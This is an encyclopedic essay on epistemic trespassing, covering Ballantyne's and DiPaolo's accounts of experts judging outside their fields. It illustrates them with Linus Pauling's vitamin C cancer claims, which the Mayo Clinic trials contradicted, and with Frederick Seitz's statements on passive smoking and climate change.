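# Epistemic trespassing and the limits of an expert's authority

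## What it means for an expert to judge outside their field

Epistemic trespassing happens when an expert in one field passes judgment on a question in another field where they lack competence. "Epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge". An astrophysicist who dismisses philosophy as useless may be trespassing, and so may a chemist who tells cancer patients what to take. This causes trouble because people have good reason to trust experts on some questions and may go on trusting them when the subject changes. The philosopher Ballantyne supplied the term and a set of definitions in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). Tom Nichols had written about the same habit in 2017, calling it "cross-expertise poaching".

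### Fields, experts and novices

Ballantyne uses "field" to mean a set of questions. The set can be very narrow, so a field need not match a university department. One such field is the question of which treatments prolong the lives of people with advanced bowel cancer, and a heart surgeon may know little about it. Borders between fields are often blurred. Biochemists and molecular biologists, for example, study some of the same questions with different tools.

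People count as experts in a field, at a given time, only if they have enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts who meet both conditions may still differ in depth of understanding and reach opposite answers. They can also be wrong. Newton was mistaken about a good deal, but Ballantyne counts him as an expert on the physics of his day because he had the evidence then available and could evaluate it. A person's home field is the one in which they meet both conditions. Every expert is a novice in most other fields, meaning that they lack the evidence or the skills to answer those fields' questions for themselves. A novice can still accept an answer on an expert's word.

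Expertise in this sense doesn't depend on degrees, posts or reputation. Ballantyne treats those as marks of social standing, which he thinks is usually what people ascribe when they call someone an expert in a whole discipline. Other philosophers make recognition part of the definition. *Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) surveys several such accounts, including one on which Robinson Crusoe would not be an expert even if he had all the right knowledge, because he has nobody to advise. Defining expertise by competence works better for studying trespassing, because if recognition made someone an expert, a Nobel laureate with a large enough following could never trespass.

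Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, a question to which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can all contribute. An expert who answers such a question alone will often lack some of the necessary evidence or skills. This gap is easy to miss because part of the question does fall within the expert's own field.

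The complaint that experts overreach is much older than the term "epistemic trespassing". In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates questions Athenians with a reputation for wisdom, first politicians, then poets, then craftsmen. The craftsmen come out best and fit the modern definition of trespassing most closely, because Socrates credits them with real knowledge of their trades, which he lacks. But success in his craft had led each of them to think himself "very wise in most important pursuits", in the translation that Ballantyne quotes, and this error overshadowed the wisdom he had. Ballantyne asks in a note whether Socrates had to trespass to reach this verdict, and answers that he did not have to. Catching someone in a contradiction may not require any knowledge of that person's trade.

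### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Ballantyne's first example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 for work on the chemical bond and the Peace Prize for 1962. Pauling had also discovered that sickle-cell anaemia comes from an inherited defect in a molecule. According to Collins and Pinch in *Dr. Golem*, he reasoned from there that all humans share another inherited defect, having lost the ability to make vitamin C at some point in their evolution. In 1970 he published a book recommending the vitamin for colds. The next year Ewan Cameron, a surgeon at the Vale of Leven Hospital in Scotland, wrote to him with encouraging results from dying cancer patients, and the two began working together. Cameron treated the patients, while Pauling pressed for larger studies, lobbied American officials and helped get the papers published.

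Cameron and Pauling's main evidence, published in *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer* (1976), was a comparison between 100 patients treated with ascorbate (vitamin C) and past patients. Nearly all of the 100 had started on ascorbate once at least two clinicians judged that conventional treatment had no more to offer. The usual dose was 10 grams a day, given intravenously for about ten days and then by mouth. For each treated patient, a doctor, Frances Meuli, picked ten past patients from the hospital's records, matched for kind of cancer, sex and age. She did not know how long the treated patients had lived. She also used the records to work out when each past patient had become untreatable, and Cameron and Pauling counted survival from that date. They reported that the treated patients lived, on average, more than 4.2 times as long as the others.

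The weak point is the date from which survival is counted. For a past patient, it could be the operation at which surgeons found the tumour inoperable, the day doctors gave up active treatment, or the final admission for terminal care. A patient counted from a final admission probably has little time left. William DeWys, a physician at the US National Cancer Institute, checked whether the two groups were counted from the same stage, according to Barrett (2007), a critic of alternative medicine. DeWys reasoned that if the groups were comparable, the time between entering hospital and becoming "untreatable" should be about the same in both. He found that Cameron had applied the label much earlier in the course of the disease, so Cameron's patients would have lived longer after it with or without vitamin C. *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials*, a 2018 review,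 raises the possibility that the Scottish patients were short of vitamin C to begin with, in which case the large doses could have corrected a deficiency and done nothing to the cancer.

Random assignment guards against such mismatches. If chance alone decides who gets the treatment, the two groups will tend to be alike in everything else, including features nobody thought to record, and the count can start at the same point for both. If neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the treatment (a double-blind trial), their hopes cannot bias the results. Cameron and Pauling understood the principle. They conceded that they had not formally randomized their patients, but they believed that their groups came close to random samples, and they defended that belief again in a second analysis, Cameron and Pauling (1978), which used some of the same patients. According to a press release from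 the Linus Pauling Institute, *Linus Pauling Rebuts New Mayo Study on Vitamin C* (1979), Pauling had asked the National Cancer Institute for a randomized double-blind trial as early as 1973, and officials had turned him down for years. Cameron worked alone in a small hospital, and in a memoir, *Vitamin C and Cancer*, he estimated that he would have needed a decade or more to collect enough similar patients.

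In 1978 the National Cancer Institute finally arranged a trial with Charles Moertel, a cancer specialist at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The trial, reported in *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (Creagan, Moertel and colleagues, 1979), randomly assigned 150 patients with advanced cancer to either 10 grams of vitamin C a day or a similar-tasting lactose placebo. The researchers could evaluate 60 patients on the vitamin and 63 on the placebo. Median survival was about seven weeks, and the two groups' survival curves essentially overlapped. Symptoms, appetite and weight changed similarly in both groups.

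Pauling replied the next day that the Mayo patients had already had chemotherapy, which damages the immune defences through which he thought vitamin C worked. By his count, only 4 of the 100 patients in Scotland had had chemotherapy. He had made the same point in a letter to Moertel in August 1978, before the trial. Collins and Pinch report that Moertel answered that patients without chemotherapy were almost impossible to find in the United States, and that if the vitamin stimulated the immune system, people with weakened immune systems might gain the most from it. Pauling had also urged Moertel to keep patients on the vitamin for a long time, because he and Cameron suspected that stopping large doses could set off sudden tumour growth.

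Moertel then tested the objection about chemotherapy. For *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (1985), his team recruited 100 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, none of whom had received chemotherapy and most of whom were in good general condition. In another double-blind trial, the team randomly assigned half the patients to take 10 grams of vitamin C a day and half to take a placebo. The vitamin neither slowed the disease nor prolonged life, and no patient with measurable disease improved. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Linus Pauling Stands By His Claim* (1985) that the Mayo team attributed the 1976 result to "case-selection bias".

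Pauling stood by his recommendation before he had read the paper. He had some cause for anger, because Richards (1991) records that Moertel had promised him a copy shortly before publication and that reporters had theirs three days before he did. By April he was writing to the journal's editor about a "fraudulent paper" and a "conspiracy to suppress the truth". In *A proposition* (Pauling and Moertel, 1986), a printed debate the following year, he still maintained that the vitamin improved the health of almost all cancer patients and somewhat lengthened their lives. Many patients had followed his advice, and Cameron cited a CBS News estimate that 100,000 Americans with cancer were taking the vitamin.

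Pauling lacked medical training, but his co-author, Cameron, was a surgeon, and another doctor had chosen the past patients. Cameron knew how to care for the dying, but judging whether a treatment has lengthened their lives takes skill in designing and reading clinical trials, in which Moertel, unlike Cameron and Pauling, was a specialist. Their inexperience shows in how much they concluded from the 1976 figures, which they took to establish that vitamin C was "of definite value" in advanced cancer. It also shows in Cameron's description of a later comparison, of some 1,800 incurable patients, as "effectively randomized" by the date on which they first came to hospital, even though treatment had not been assigned by chance.

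Nobody had run a randomized trial before Moertel's, so at first the evidence was missing for everyone. Pauling's mistake at that stage was to reach a firm conclusion without it. After 1985 the evidence existed and he rejected it. The question was also a hybridized one, because how ascorbic acid behaves in the body is a matter of biochemistry, close to Pauling's home field. His real competence there may have made it harder for him to see its limits.

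The Mayo patients took their vitamin C by mouth, whereas Cameron's had started with an infusion, which delivers far more of it to the blood. A 2022 review, *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer*, attributes the conflicting results to this difference. That seems too generous, since the infusions lasted only about ten days and the flaws in the 1976 comparison could have produced a large gap on their own. Still, trials of oral vitamin C cannot settle what the intravenous form does, and researchers have resumed studying it. The New Daily (2026) concludes that Pauling was wrong in important ways but not entirely. Even if infusions proved more effective, his 1976 judgment would not have been competent. He did not even raise the difference in his 1979 rebuttal. On Ballantyne's account, trespassers who arrive at the truth do so by luck, because they have not responded reliably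 or responsibly to the evidence.

### Pseudoexperts, pundits and people who only ask

Fuhrer and colleagues distinguish trespassers from pseudoexperts. A pseudoexpert seeks public recognition as an expert in some domain and acts like one, but is unable or unwilling to do the job properly, in a domain where real experts would do it better. Their main example is Stéphane Bourgoin, whom the French media treated for 30 years as an authority on serial killers, although he had invented both his FBI training and his interviews with 77 murderers. Bourgoin apparently had no field of his own to stray from. Neil deGrasse Tyson, however, is an astrophysicist who does not claim to be a philosopher when he remarks on philosophy, so he may be trespassing without being a pseudoexpert.

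The two categories can overlap, and an expert can become a pseudoexpert within their own field. Fuhrer and colleagues give the microbiologist Didier Raoult as an example, because he kept promoting hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 after ample evidence had accumulated that it did not work. Pauling arguably belongs in both categories, since he ran an institute for a branch of medicine he had named himself and made public recommendations about cancer treatment. His sincerity does not exclude him, because the definition of a pseudoexpert includes people who are simply unable to do what they offer to do.

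Pundits comment in the media on more subjects than anyone could master. Fuhrer and colleagues observe that they usually present themselves as educated outsiders who can see past the narrowness of specialists, and so do not claim to be experts. A pundit with no home field has no competence elsewhere that an audience could mistake for competence on the subject being discussed. The same is true of laypeople with opinions about vaccines or trade policy. Ballantyne is willing to call it trespassing when laypeople knowingly reject what the experts say, but he sets their case aside to concentrate on scholars and researchers.

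Experts do not trespass if they merely investigate a question in another field or put questions to its experts. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions, and he thinks it is often better to look into another field's questions than to adopt views on them. Pauling took a step in that direction in 1973 when he asked for a randomized trial, a request anyone can make without a medical degree. Experts can also make conditional claims. A metaphysician may argue that if neuroscientists have shown a particular thing about the brain, then certain conclusions follow about free will, and Ballantyne counts such a claim as part of the metaphysician's own field.

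Ballantyne argues that the fault in trespassing lies mainly in the trespasser's confidence, and that outsiders who recognise their position should usually lower it. Another view is that trespassers wrong their audience by misleading people who rely on experts because they cannot check the answers themselves. Defenders of boundary crossing (a neutral term for an expert's speaking to a question in another field, whether or not it is justified) reply that this is often legitimate, since many questions need several fields and the borders between fields are themselves disputed. Much of this disagreement depends on matters of fact. If skill carried over easily from one field to another, outsiders would have less reason to doubt themselves, and if experts noticed when it did not, they could correct themselves. Fewer novices would be misled if they could tell when an expert was speaking outside their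 field. Otherwise, it matters a great deal whether rules can keep experts within their field.

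## The view that experts should lower their confidence outside their field

Ballantyne thinks trespassing is bad for trespassers themselves, even when nobody else believes them. In the preface to his 1944 book about biology, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger remarked that people usually expect scientists not to write on topics they have not mastered, as a matter of *noblesse oblige* (the duty of privileged people to treat others generously). Ballantyne takes him to mean kindness towards novices and the experts in the other field. He agrees, but adds that trespassers are also "unkind to themselves", because they end up with confident beliefs that rest on poor grounds.

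He also thinks trespassing is common, even among researchers who aren't famous, because they now work on so many hybridized questions. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning 2018) mentions human freedom, rationality, the mind and ethics as topics on which researchers from several fields now share questions.

### The reasoning of a reflective trespasser

Ballantyne's longest example of a hybridized question is whether people have free will. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers treated this as a question about concepts and metaphysics. They proposed principles about what freedom is and tested them against imagined cases. Since then, scientists who study conscious intention have claimed to find unconscious precursors of choices that seem free. Ethicists have connected freedom with responsibility and blame, and experimental philosophers have studied what influences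 people's judgments about the imagined cases. A metaphysician who knows only the older methods now lacks much of the relevant evidence.

Experts can fall short on such a question in three ways. They may lack both the other field's evidence and the skills to interpret it, like a metaphysician who has read none of the brain research and could not judge its quality. They may lack only the evidence, like a neuroscientist who works on vision and has never read the studies of intention. Or they may lack only the skills, like a metaphysician who has read all those studies but cannot tell a sound experiment from a flawed one.

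Suppose a metaphysician believes people have no free will, and then realises that she is in one of these positions. Ballantyne says she could reason as follows. She knows that another field has evidence or skills relevant to her answer, and she has good reason to think she is not an expert in that field. She has therefore formed her judgment without some of the evidence or skills it needed, which is not a reliable or responsible way to answer the question. So she seems to have violated a norm of good thinking, and this gives her a reason to be less confident in her answer.

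Ballantyne generalises this into a principle. If experts accept a claim but recognise that they lack another field's evidence about it, or the skills to evaluate that evidence, they have reason to lower their confidence in the claim unless they have reason to accept a "defence". A defence is a reason to think that they violated no norm by accepting the claim. The burden of finding one is therefore on the trespasser.

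The principle applies only to experts who recognise what they lack. Ballantyne predicts that many trespassers never will, since people who know little about a subject are often unaware of how little they know. Being unaware does not make their beliefs any better grounded, but it means they have not yet had the warning that a more reflective trespasser has.

### Higher-order evidence and the mechanic's two tests

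Recognising that one has trespassed is a kind of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one formed a belief rather than whether the belief is true. Suppose an accountant adds up a long column of figures and then discovers that she has a high fever. The fever doesn't change the correct total, but it is a reason to trust her answer less until she has checked it. Such evidence can remove a person's justification entirely. DiPaolo, in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, describes this happening when people learn that a cognitive malfunction produced their belief. A trespasser's case is slightly different because her mind may be working perfectly well, and her reason for doubt is that she knew too little about the field.

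Not all philosophers accept that higher-order evidence has this power. Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, lists Bergmann, Lasonen-Aarnio, and Baker-Hytch and Benton among the critics. If they are right, an accountant who added correctly might keep her justification despite the fever. This would help a trespasser less, because her reasoning has a gap whether or not she knows about it. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, accepts another objection, DiPaolo's, that higher-order evidence alone cannot explain what is wrong with trespassing.

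Knowing that one has ignored some relevant evidence is not always a reason for doubt. Ballantyne gives the example of a mechanic who has two fairly reliable tests for a particular engine problem, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds no problem, he can reasonably believe that there isn't one and skip the slow test. He doesn't know what the slow test would show, but he knows that the quick one is reliable.

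A trespasser would be in the same position if she could reasonably think that her own field's resources were enough. Ballantyne replies that she can't, because she knows the question is hybridized and so has reason to doubt that one field is enough.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because Ballantyne describes hybridized questions in two ways that do not always cover the same questions. On the stricter description, a reliable answer requires evidence or skills from more than one field, so an expert in a single field can never be in the mechanic's position. On the looser one, experts in different fields could each try to answer the question with their own resources. A question can fit the looser description even if one field's methods are enough on their own, as either of the mechanic's tests is. Free will may be hybridized in the strict sense for some people and not for others. A metaphysician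 who thinks that the very idea of free will is self-contradictory can argue that no brain study could show that we have it, but she needs scientific evidence if her reasons concern how people actually make decisions.

### Learning the science or narrowing the question

Trespassers can stop trespassing by acquiring the expertise they lack. When scientists claimed to have discovered that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to understand how it bore on the debate. Ballantyne admires this but thinks it is unusual. Most philosophers and scientists interested in free will have not learned each other's field, and no one could do what Mele did for every hybridized question they want to have a view on.

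Trespassers can also retreat to a narrower question that belongs to their own field alone. A metaphysician could stop judging whether people are free and judge only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Ballantyne doubts that even this question is purely metaphysical. Philosophers often argue about compatibility by appealing to intuitions about imagined cases, and experimental philosophers have evidence about what prompts those intuitions. The question also depends on what laws of nature are, which philosophers of science study. Retreating works only if the larger question divides into parts that single fields can handle, and here the first part one might try has become hybridized too.

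The metaphysician can more safely say only what would follow if the neuroscientists were right, and Ballantyne allows this. But this leaves open whether people are free, and anyone who wants to know still has to find out whether the neuroscientists are right. Even stating the condition properly may take some neuroscience. Before she can say what follows from the existence of unconscious precursors, she has to know what the experiments measured and whether a precursor is a decision already made or only a leaning towards one.

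### Three defences

Ballantyne considers three defences that would allow trespassers to keep their confidence, and argues that each is rarely available.

One defence is that the other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the trespasser's view. Ballantyne takes this line on astrology. He admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but he does not think these reliably establish their claims, so he feels free to dismiss them. The defence would also work for a metaphysician who denies free will and has good reason to think that scientific evidence could only support her. But in most interdisciplinary debates there is evidence on both sides, and outsiders are bad at telling which fields are worthless. Many philosophers from other specialities have told Ballantyne that the Gettier problem, a famous puzzle in his own speciality about the definition of knowledge, was "a complete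 waste of time". To accept this defence reasonably, an expert would have to rely on people who know both fields or study the other field herself, and if she studied it she would no longer be trespassing.

Dawkins could say about the philosophy of religion what Ballantyne says about astrology, so the two cases can differ only in the reasons each man can give. An outsider who dismisses astrology can cite scientists who have examined its claims and rejected them. Dawkins would need comparable support, and his own low opinion of the field is not enough.

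Trespassers may also argue that their own evidence settles the matter, whatever the other field may hold. Ballantyne replies that it would be odd for debate on a hybridized question to continue if someone had conclusive evidence, so anyone who thinks they have it should explain why informed people still disagree. This is a good reason for caution but not a decisive one, because experts can take a long time to give up a mistaken view. An outsider who can explain why the debate continues has met Ballantyne's demand.

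Ballantyne expects trespassers to appeal most often to the remaining defence, that their skills transfer to the new field. Dawkins has written that he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists would lack. Tyson may believe that his scientific training taught him critical thinking and that philosophy requires nothing else. Even if they are right about the skills, they also need the field's evidence, and someone who can interpret that evidence may still not have it.

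Ballantyne also gives two reasons to doubt that trespassers have the skills. The first is that they usually have no track record in the new field. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims he can play it like Oscar Peterson, the sensible response is to ask to hear him play. His excellent record in classical music is not enough to show that he can, because in experiments even small changes of setting can stop a skill from carrying over. The second reason is that general thinking skills depend on background knowledge. People who try to "consider both sides" of an unfamiliar subject may not know the other side's best arguments. Ballantyne makes an exception for experts who know from the start that the two fields share a deep structure.

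In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith complains that Ballantyne offers little evidence about when and how far skills transfer. Ballantyne does describe several experiments, but most tested schoolchildren or students, and none examined accomplished scientists who had moved into another discipline. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which for them means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously.

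The mechanic's defence for skipping the slow test is that the evidence he has is reliable enough without it. This is not one of the three defences, because he doesn't think the slow test is irrelevant, his own test isn't conclusive, and he isn't carrying a skill into a new field. An expert could sometimes say the same about a question that several fields share, and Ballantyne leaves room for defences he has not considered.

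Watson describes a haematologist in roughly this position. The haematologist is in charge of a patient's care and rejects a cancer specialist's recommendation of a bone marrow transplant because the patient cannot get enough nourishment to qualify for one. The haematologist makes this judgment about cancer treatment without claiming to be an expert in it or using any of Ballantyne's defences. The judgment is justified by knowledge of the patient's whole condition, together with the general medical understanding that both doctors share. Watson concludes that crossing into another field is not always suspicious, even at first sight.

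### How far confidence should fall

Ballantyne leaves open how much confidence a trespasser should give up. The answer depends heavily on how likely it is that her competence carries over, as a simple calculation shows. The calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and is not Ballantyne's. Let t be the chance that an expert's competence carries over to the new question. If it does, she is as reliable there as in her home field, and if it does not, she is only as reliable as a novice. Then:

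expected reliability = t × (reliability at home) + (1 − t) × (reliability as a novice)

Suppose that every question has two possible answers, that the expert is right 90% of the time in her own field, and that a novice is right 55% of the time. If t is 0.3, her expected reliability outside her field is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.655. She should be about 65% confident in her answer, and she is badly overconfident if she speaks with her usual 90% confidence.

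If t is 0.9, the result is 0.865, and she hardly needs to lower her confidence. Two experts could therefore both accept Ballantyne's principle and act on it very differently, because experts who are more optimistic about their own skills will lower their confidence less. Trespassers who overestimate t will correct too little while believing that they have been modest.

The size of t also matters to Ballantyne's advice. His principle is only that trespassers have some reason to reduce their confidence, but he concludes that they should often give up confident answers to hybridized questions altogether, unless they gain expertise in the other field. This is sensible if t is usually low, but if t is often high, many experts could lower their confidence slightly and remain fairly confident.

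The calculation so far leaves out what the other field's experts think. Suppose the outsider, whose expected reliability is 0.655, meets an expert who is right about such questions 90% of the time and who gives the opposite answer. If their errors are independent and the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the chance that the outsider is right falls to about 17%. She should then change her answer, not just hold it less firmly. Pauling was in a similar position after the second Mayo trial, when both the specialists and their evidence were against him.

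### Whether the argument proves too much

Ballantyne suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions". His examples include whether people are rational, what knowledge is and whether there is a God, and work on each now draws on evidence from several fields. Philosophers have used evolutionary biology to argue against the existence of objective moral truths, and neuroscience to argue for judging actions by their consequences. If nearly every important question spans several fields and the defences of trespassing nearly always fail, then hardly anyone is entitled to a confident answer to any of these questions. Some readers will take this conclusion as a sign that the argument is wrong.

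Ballantyne accepts the conclusion. One of his two theses is that people have good reason to be far less confident in their answers to many important questions. However, he does not think people are trespassing when they go on trusting their senses or memories, even though some philosophers use specialised arguments to deny that we can. A reviewer of his later book *Knowing Our Limits*, writing in the magazine The Philosopher, notes that he explicitly denies arguing for more scepticism, but takes the lesson of the book's middle chapters to be that many of us should be less sure of many controversial beliefs. For instance, people who discover a large literature they have not read, and cannot identify a particular bias in it, should become less confident about its subject. It is hard to see how someone could follow this advice consistently without becoming more sceptical, at least about controversial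 matters.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument applies equally to experts on every side of a hybridized question. On free will, the metaphysician lacks the neuroscientist's evidence and the neuroscientist lacks the metaphysician's training. If both lower their confidence, neither becomes an authority the other can defer to. Pauling, by contrast, could have deferred to specialists in clinical trials, who had the skills he lacked. The metaphor of trespassing suggests that every question belongs to someone, but some hybridized questions don't. Smith makes a related complaint in Noahpinion, that Ballantyne never settles who decides which people are trespassing.

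The symmetry does not refute Ballantyne, because two people who each have half of the evidence may both be wrong to feel sure, even if nobody has all of it. But because of the symmetry, his principle gives them little guidance on what to believe instead, beyond holding their present views less firmly.

Smith also objects that Ballantyne counts the harms of trespassing and hardly considers its benefits, such as the new ideas that outsiders bring. Ballantyne can accept much of this, because he doesn't object to outsiders investigating questions in another field. A chemist can suggest a cancer treatment, explain why it might work and press for a trial without being confident that it works. Ballantyne's view would still sacrifice any benefits that depend on overconfidence. Perhaps some outsiders would have given up if they had estimated their chances correctly.

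### Crossing with a colleague

Ballantyne suggests that if people have to trespass to answer most important questions, perhaps they should never do it alone. He borrows the term "easement" from property law, where it means a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose, such as walking across it. Experts could obtain an easement into another field by working with people who belong there. Suppose your colleague is a representative source of the other field's evidence, skills and likely criticisms. If she tests your answer to a hybridized question and says it sounds right, your view becomes more reasonable, even though you still do not know her field.

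Ballantyne has followed his own advice. His argument is hybridized, since he is a philosopher who relies on psychological research about skill and self-assessment. He thanks the psychologist David Dunning for comments on the paper and wrote the short summary of it with him. He also took up a fellowship in 2018 to gain experience in social psychology and cognitive science, according to the John Templeton Foundation (2021), which funded the fellowship.

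Ballantyne hopes institutions can make such partnerships more common. In the 1930s and 1940s, Otto Neurath and other philosophers of the Vienna Circle promoted the "unity of science" through congresses and an encyclopaedia. From 1946 to the early 1970s, Harvard had a Department of Social Relations, in which anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists tried to work out a joint theory of human behaviour. He also points to research on how people from different disciplines can combine what they know, even though they often differ in vocabulary, goals and how they see the problem.

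The value of an easement depends on how reliable the colleague is on the question. In the earlier illustration, the outsider had a 65.5% chance of being right. If a colleague who is right 90% of the time independently gives the same answer, that chance rises to about 94%. If the colleague is no better than a novice on this question, it rises only to about 70%. The outsider may be unable to tell these two colleagues apart, because both have relevant jobs and both agree with the outsider.

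Ballantyne recognises the problem in a note, where he asks how trespassers who don't understand the other field's evidence can know that their collaborators are representative, and what to do if the collaborators disagree with other well-qualified experts. He doesn't answer either question. He adds a condition to the version of the proposal in his later book, which Watson quotes: "you can recognize your colleague's expertise". This makes the proposal more accurate, but it doesn't explain how an outsider could meet the condition.

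Pauling's collaborator Cameron was a surgeon, the kind of partner the easement seems to require. But Cameron did not specialize in clinical trials, so he was also trespassing when he vouched for their comparison of patients. *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) examines cases like this, in which scientists tell their collaborators things outside their own expertise. It concludes that such testimony can seriously hamper joint work, but doesn't always and may even help. In Pauling's case it probably made things worse, because he could mistake an outsider's opinion for a medical expert's.

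Cameron's agreement was also not independent. He already favoured the vitamin when he first wrote to Pauling, so Pauling would have learned little from his agreement. Experts who want a real test of their answer need a colleague they did not choose for agreeing with it.

Choosing a colleague well may itself require trespassing. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that outsiders come very close to trespassing when they use general criteria to decide which expert to trust. I might trust one expert over another who has a financial interest in the matter, but I would need expertise I lack to judge reliably whether the first expert's interests are less compromising. If this is right, an outsider who relies on a colleague for lack of competence in a field still needs some of that competence to choose the colleague well.

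Consulting several people reduces the problem but does not remove it. It is usually easier to find out what most specialists in a field think than whether they are right, and a colleague with unusual opinions will stand out against the others. Levy and Varley's condition, that a trespasser must know how and to whom to defer, still applies after the trespasser has found a partner. Before telling the public that vitamin C worked, Pauling could have asked several specialists in clinical trials who had no stake in the vitamin what was wrong with the 1976 comparison.

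## The view that the wrong lies in misleading people who rely on experts

Ballantyne's principle covers only experts who recognise what they lack. It did not apply to Pauling, who never concluded that he lacked expertise on cancer, even though he is one of the clearest examples of a trespasser. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, objects to Ballantyne's account because trespassers who never realise that they have left their field have no higher-order evidence to heed, yet still do something wrong. DiPaolo argues that they abuse the authority experts have over people who cannot check what they say.

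### Four requirements

DiPaolo thinks an account of what is wrong with trespassing has to meet four requirements. It should explain what is wrong in the cases that first made people interested in trespassing. It should also explain what is wrong when trespassers don't acknowledge that they are trespassing. Both explanations should depend on the fact that trespassers are experts. Finally, the account should explain why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others.

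Ballantyne's principle fails the second requirement. But people can unknowingly violate the norm behind it by judging when they lack the necessary evidence or skills. So Ballantyne can say that Pauling was at fault as soon as Pauling reached a firm conclusion about cancer, whatever Pauling believed about his own abilities.

This answer has trouble meeting the third requirement. A bus driver who reads one newspaper article and becomes certain that vitamin C prolongs the lives of cancer patients lacks the same skills Pauling lacked and violates the same norm. If nothing else was wrong with Pauling's judgment, his expertise in chemistry had nothing to do with the error. Ballantyne could reply that expertise explains why trespassers are so confident. But that makes expertise only a cause of their mistake, which is still the same mistake the bus driver makes.

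Ballantyne partly meets the first requirement. He explains why Pauling's confidence was unjustified, but most people are more alarmed that cancer patients believed him. On the fourth, Ballantyne can rank trespassers by how confident and how ignorant they are, but he cannot distinguish between two equally confident and equally ignorant chemists if one tells only his wife about vitamin C and the other tells the whole country. Ballantyne agrees that trespassing can be unkind to novices, but his principle concerns only what trespassers should believe.

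He could reject the third requirement. He wanted to know how confident people should be when they discover that they have judged outside their field, and advice on that is no worse if it also helps non-experts, such as bus drivers. The requirement is persuasive only to someone who already thinks that trespassing is a special wrong that only experts can commit.

### Authority over people who cannot check

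DiPaolo's account starts with novices, who are vulnerable because they depend on experts and usually won't notice when an expert's claim is bad. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* argues that this dependence gives the relationship between experts and novices a moral side. Some philosophers had already argued that scientists owe it to their colleagues to be responsible about what they tell them, and the paper extends this argument to the public.

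Novices may also be unable to tell where an expert's competence ends. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes this concern under the heading "abuse of authority". The public trusts scientists to use their position only for subjects they know about, and so tends to believe them on other subjects too. DiPaolo concludes that experts must not speak on matters outside their expertise when listeners could easily mistake what they say for expert opinion.

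He meets the second requirement by describing the wrong as a kind of neglect. A driver who changes lanes without checking the mirror endangers a cyclist even if he never saw the cyclist and meant no harm. In the same way, Pauling could neglect his readers while sincerely believing that he was helping them. But we usually call people negligent only if they could have been expected to notice the danger. If a careful expert would miss the border between two fields, it is harder to say that an expert who crosses it has neglected anyone.

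The account meets the third requirement too, since people without authority cannot abuse it. It also explains how people who are trying to be sensible can be harmed. *Misplaced trust in expertise* describes someone who agrees that experts are best placed to judge whether vaccines are safe, but relies on an untrustworthy one.

However, novices who trust a trespasser aren't always worse off. In the earlier illustration, which used invented numbers, the expert was right 65.5% of the time outside her field and a novice 55%. A novice who adopts her answer will be right more often, although he will be far too confident if he trusts her as much as he would in her own field. He is worse off if he would otherwise have asked a specialist, or if he does something that only near certainty could justify, such as refusing a treatment. The harm therefore depends on what listeners would have done without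 the trespasser, which DiPaolo's rule doesn't take into account.

### An engineer, Frederick Seitz and Scott Atlas

An engineer who talks at length about politics at dinner may know very little about it and be extremely sure of himself, so Ballantyne would find plenty to criticise. The other guests are unlikely to think that engineering has taught him how to run a country, though, and most will feel free to argue. He has hardly any authority over them on this subject, so on DiPaolo's account he does little wrong. But if he assured them that the radiation from a nearby power station was harmless, they might well take this for an expert's opinion, even if he had only designed bridges.

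Frederick Seitz, an American physicist known for his work on solids, had much more authority. He was president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1960s. From 1979 he directed a programme through which the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds gave $45 million to medical researchers, according to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). He could distribute grants without judging whether smoking is dangerous, so this was not yet trespassing. But in 1994 he wrote that there was no good scientific evidence that passive smoking was truly dangerous under normal circumstances. That was a judgment about epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations and what causes it.

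Seitz also spoke out on climate change. In a 1996 Wall Street Journal article, he accused the scientists behind a United Nations climate report of corrupting the review process. In 1998 he wrote a letter supporting a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to limit greenhouse gases, and signed it as a past president of the Academy. The letter came with a paper whose layout resembled that of the Academy's own journal. The Academy publicly denied any involvement in the petition.

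Pomona College Magazine's *Fire & Water* (2019) notes that the scientists in Oreskes and Conway's book were mostly physicists who had made their names working on weapons systems. The book, as summarised in *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (Kourany and Carrier 2020), describes how a small group of politically conservative scientists worked behind the scenes to delay public recognition of acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Seitz was a leading member, though nobody can say how much of the delay was due to him. He fits DiPaolo's account well, because he presented himself to readers as a former head of the Academy and few of them could have checked his claims. The tobacco money is a separate reason to distrust him that would apply equally to a lung specialist.

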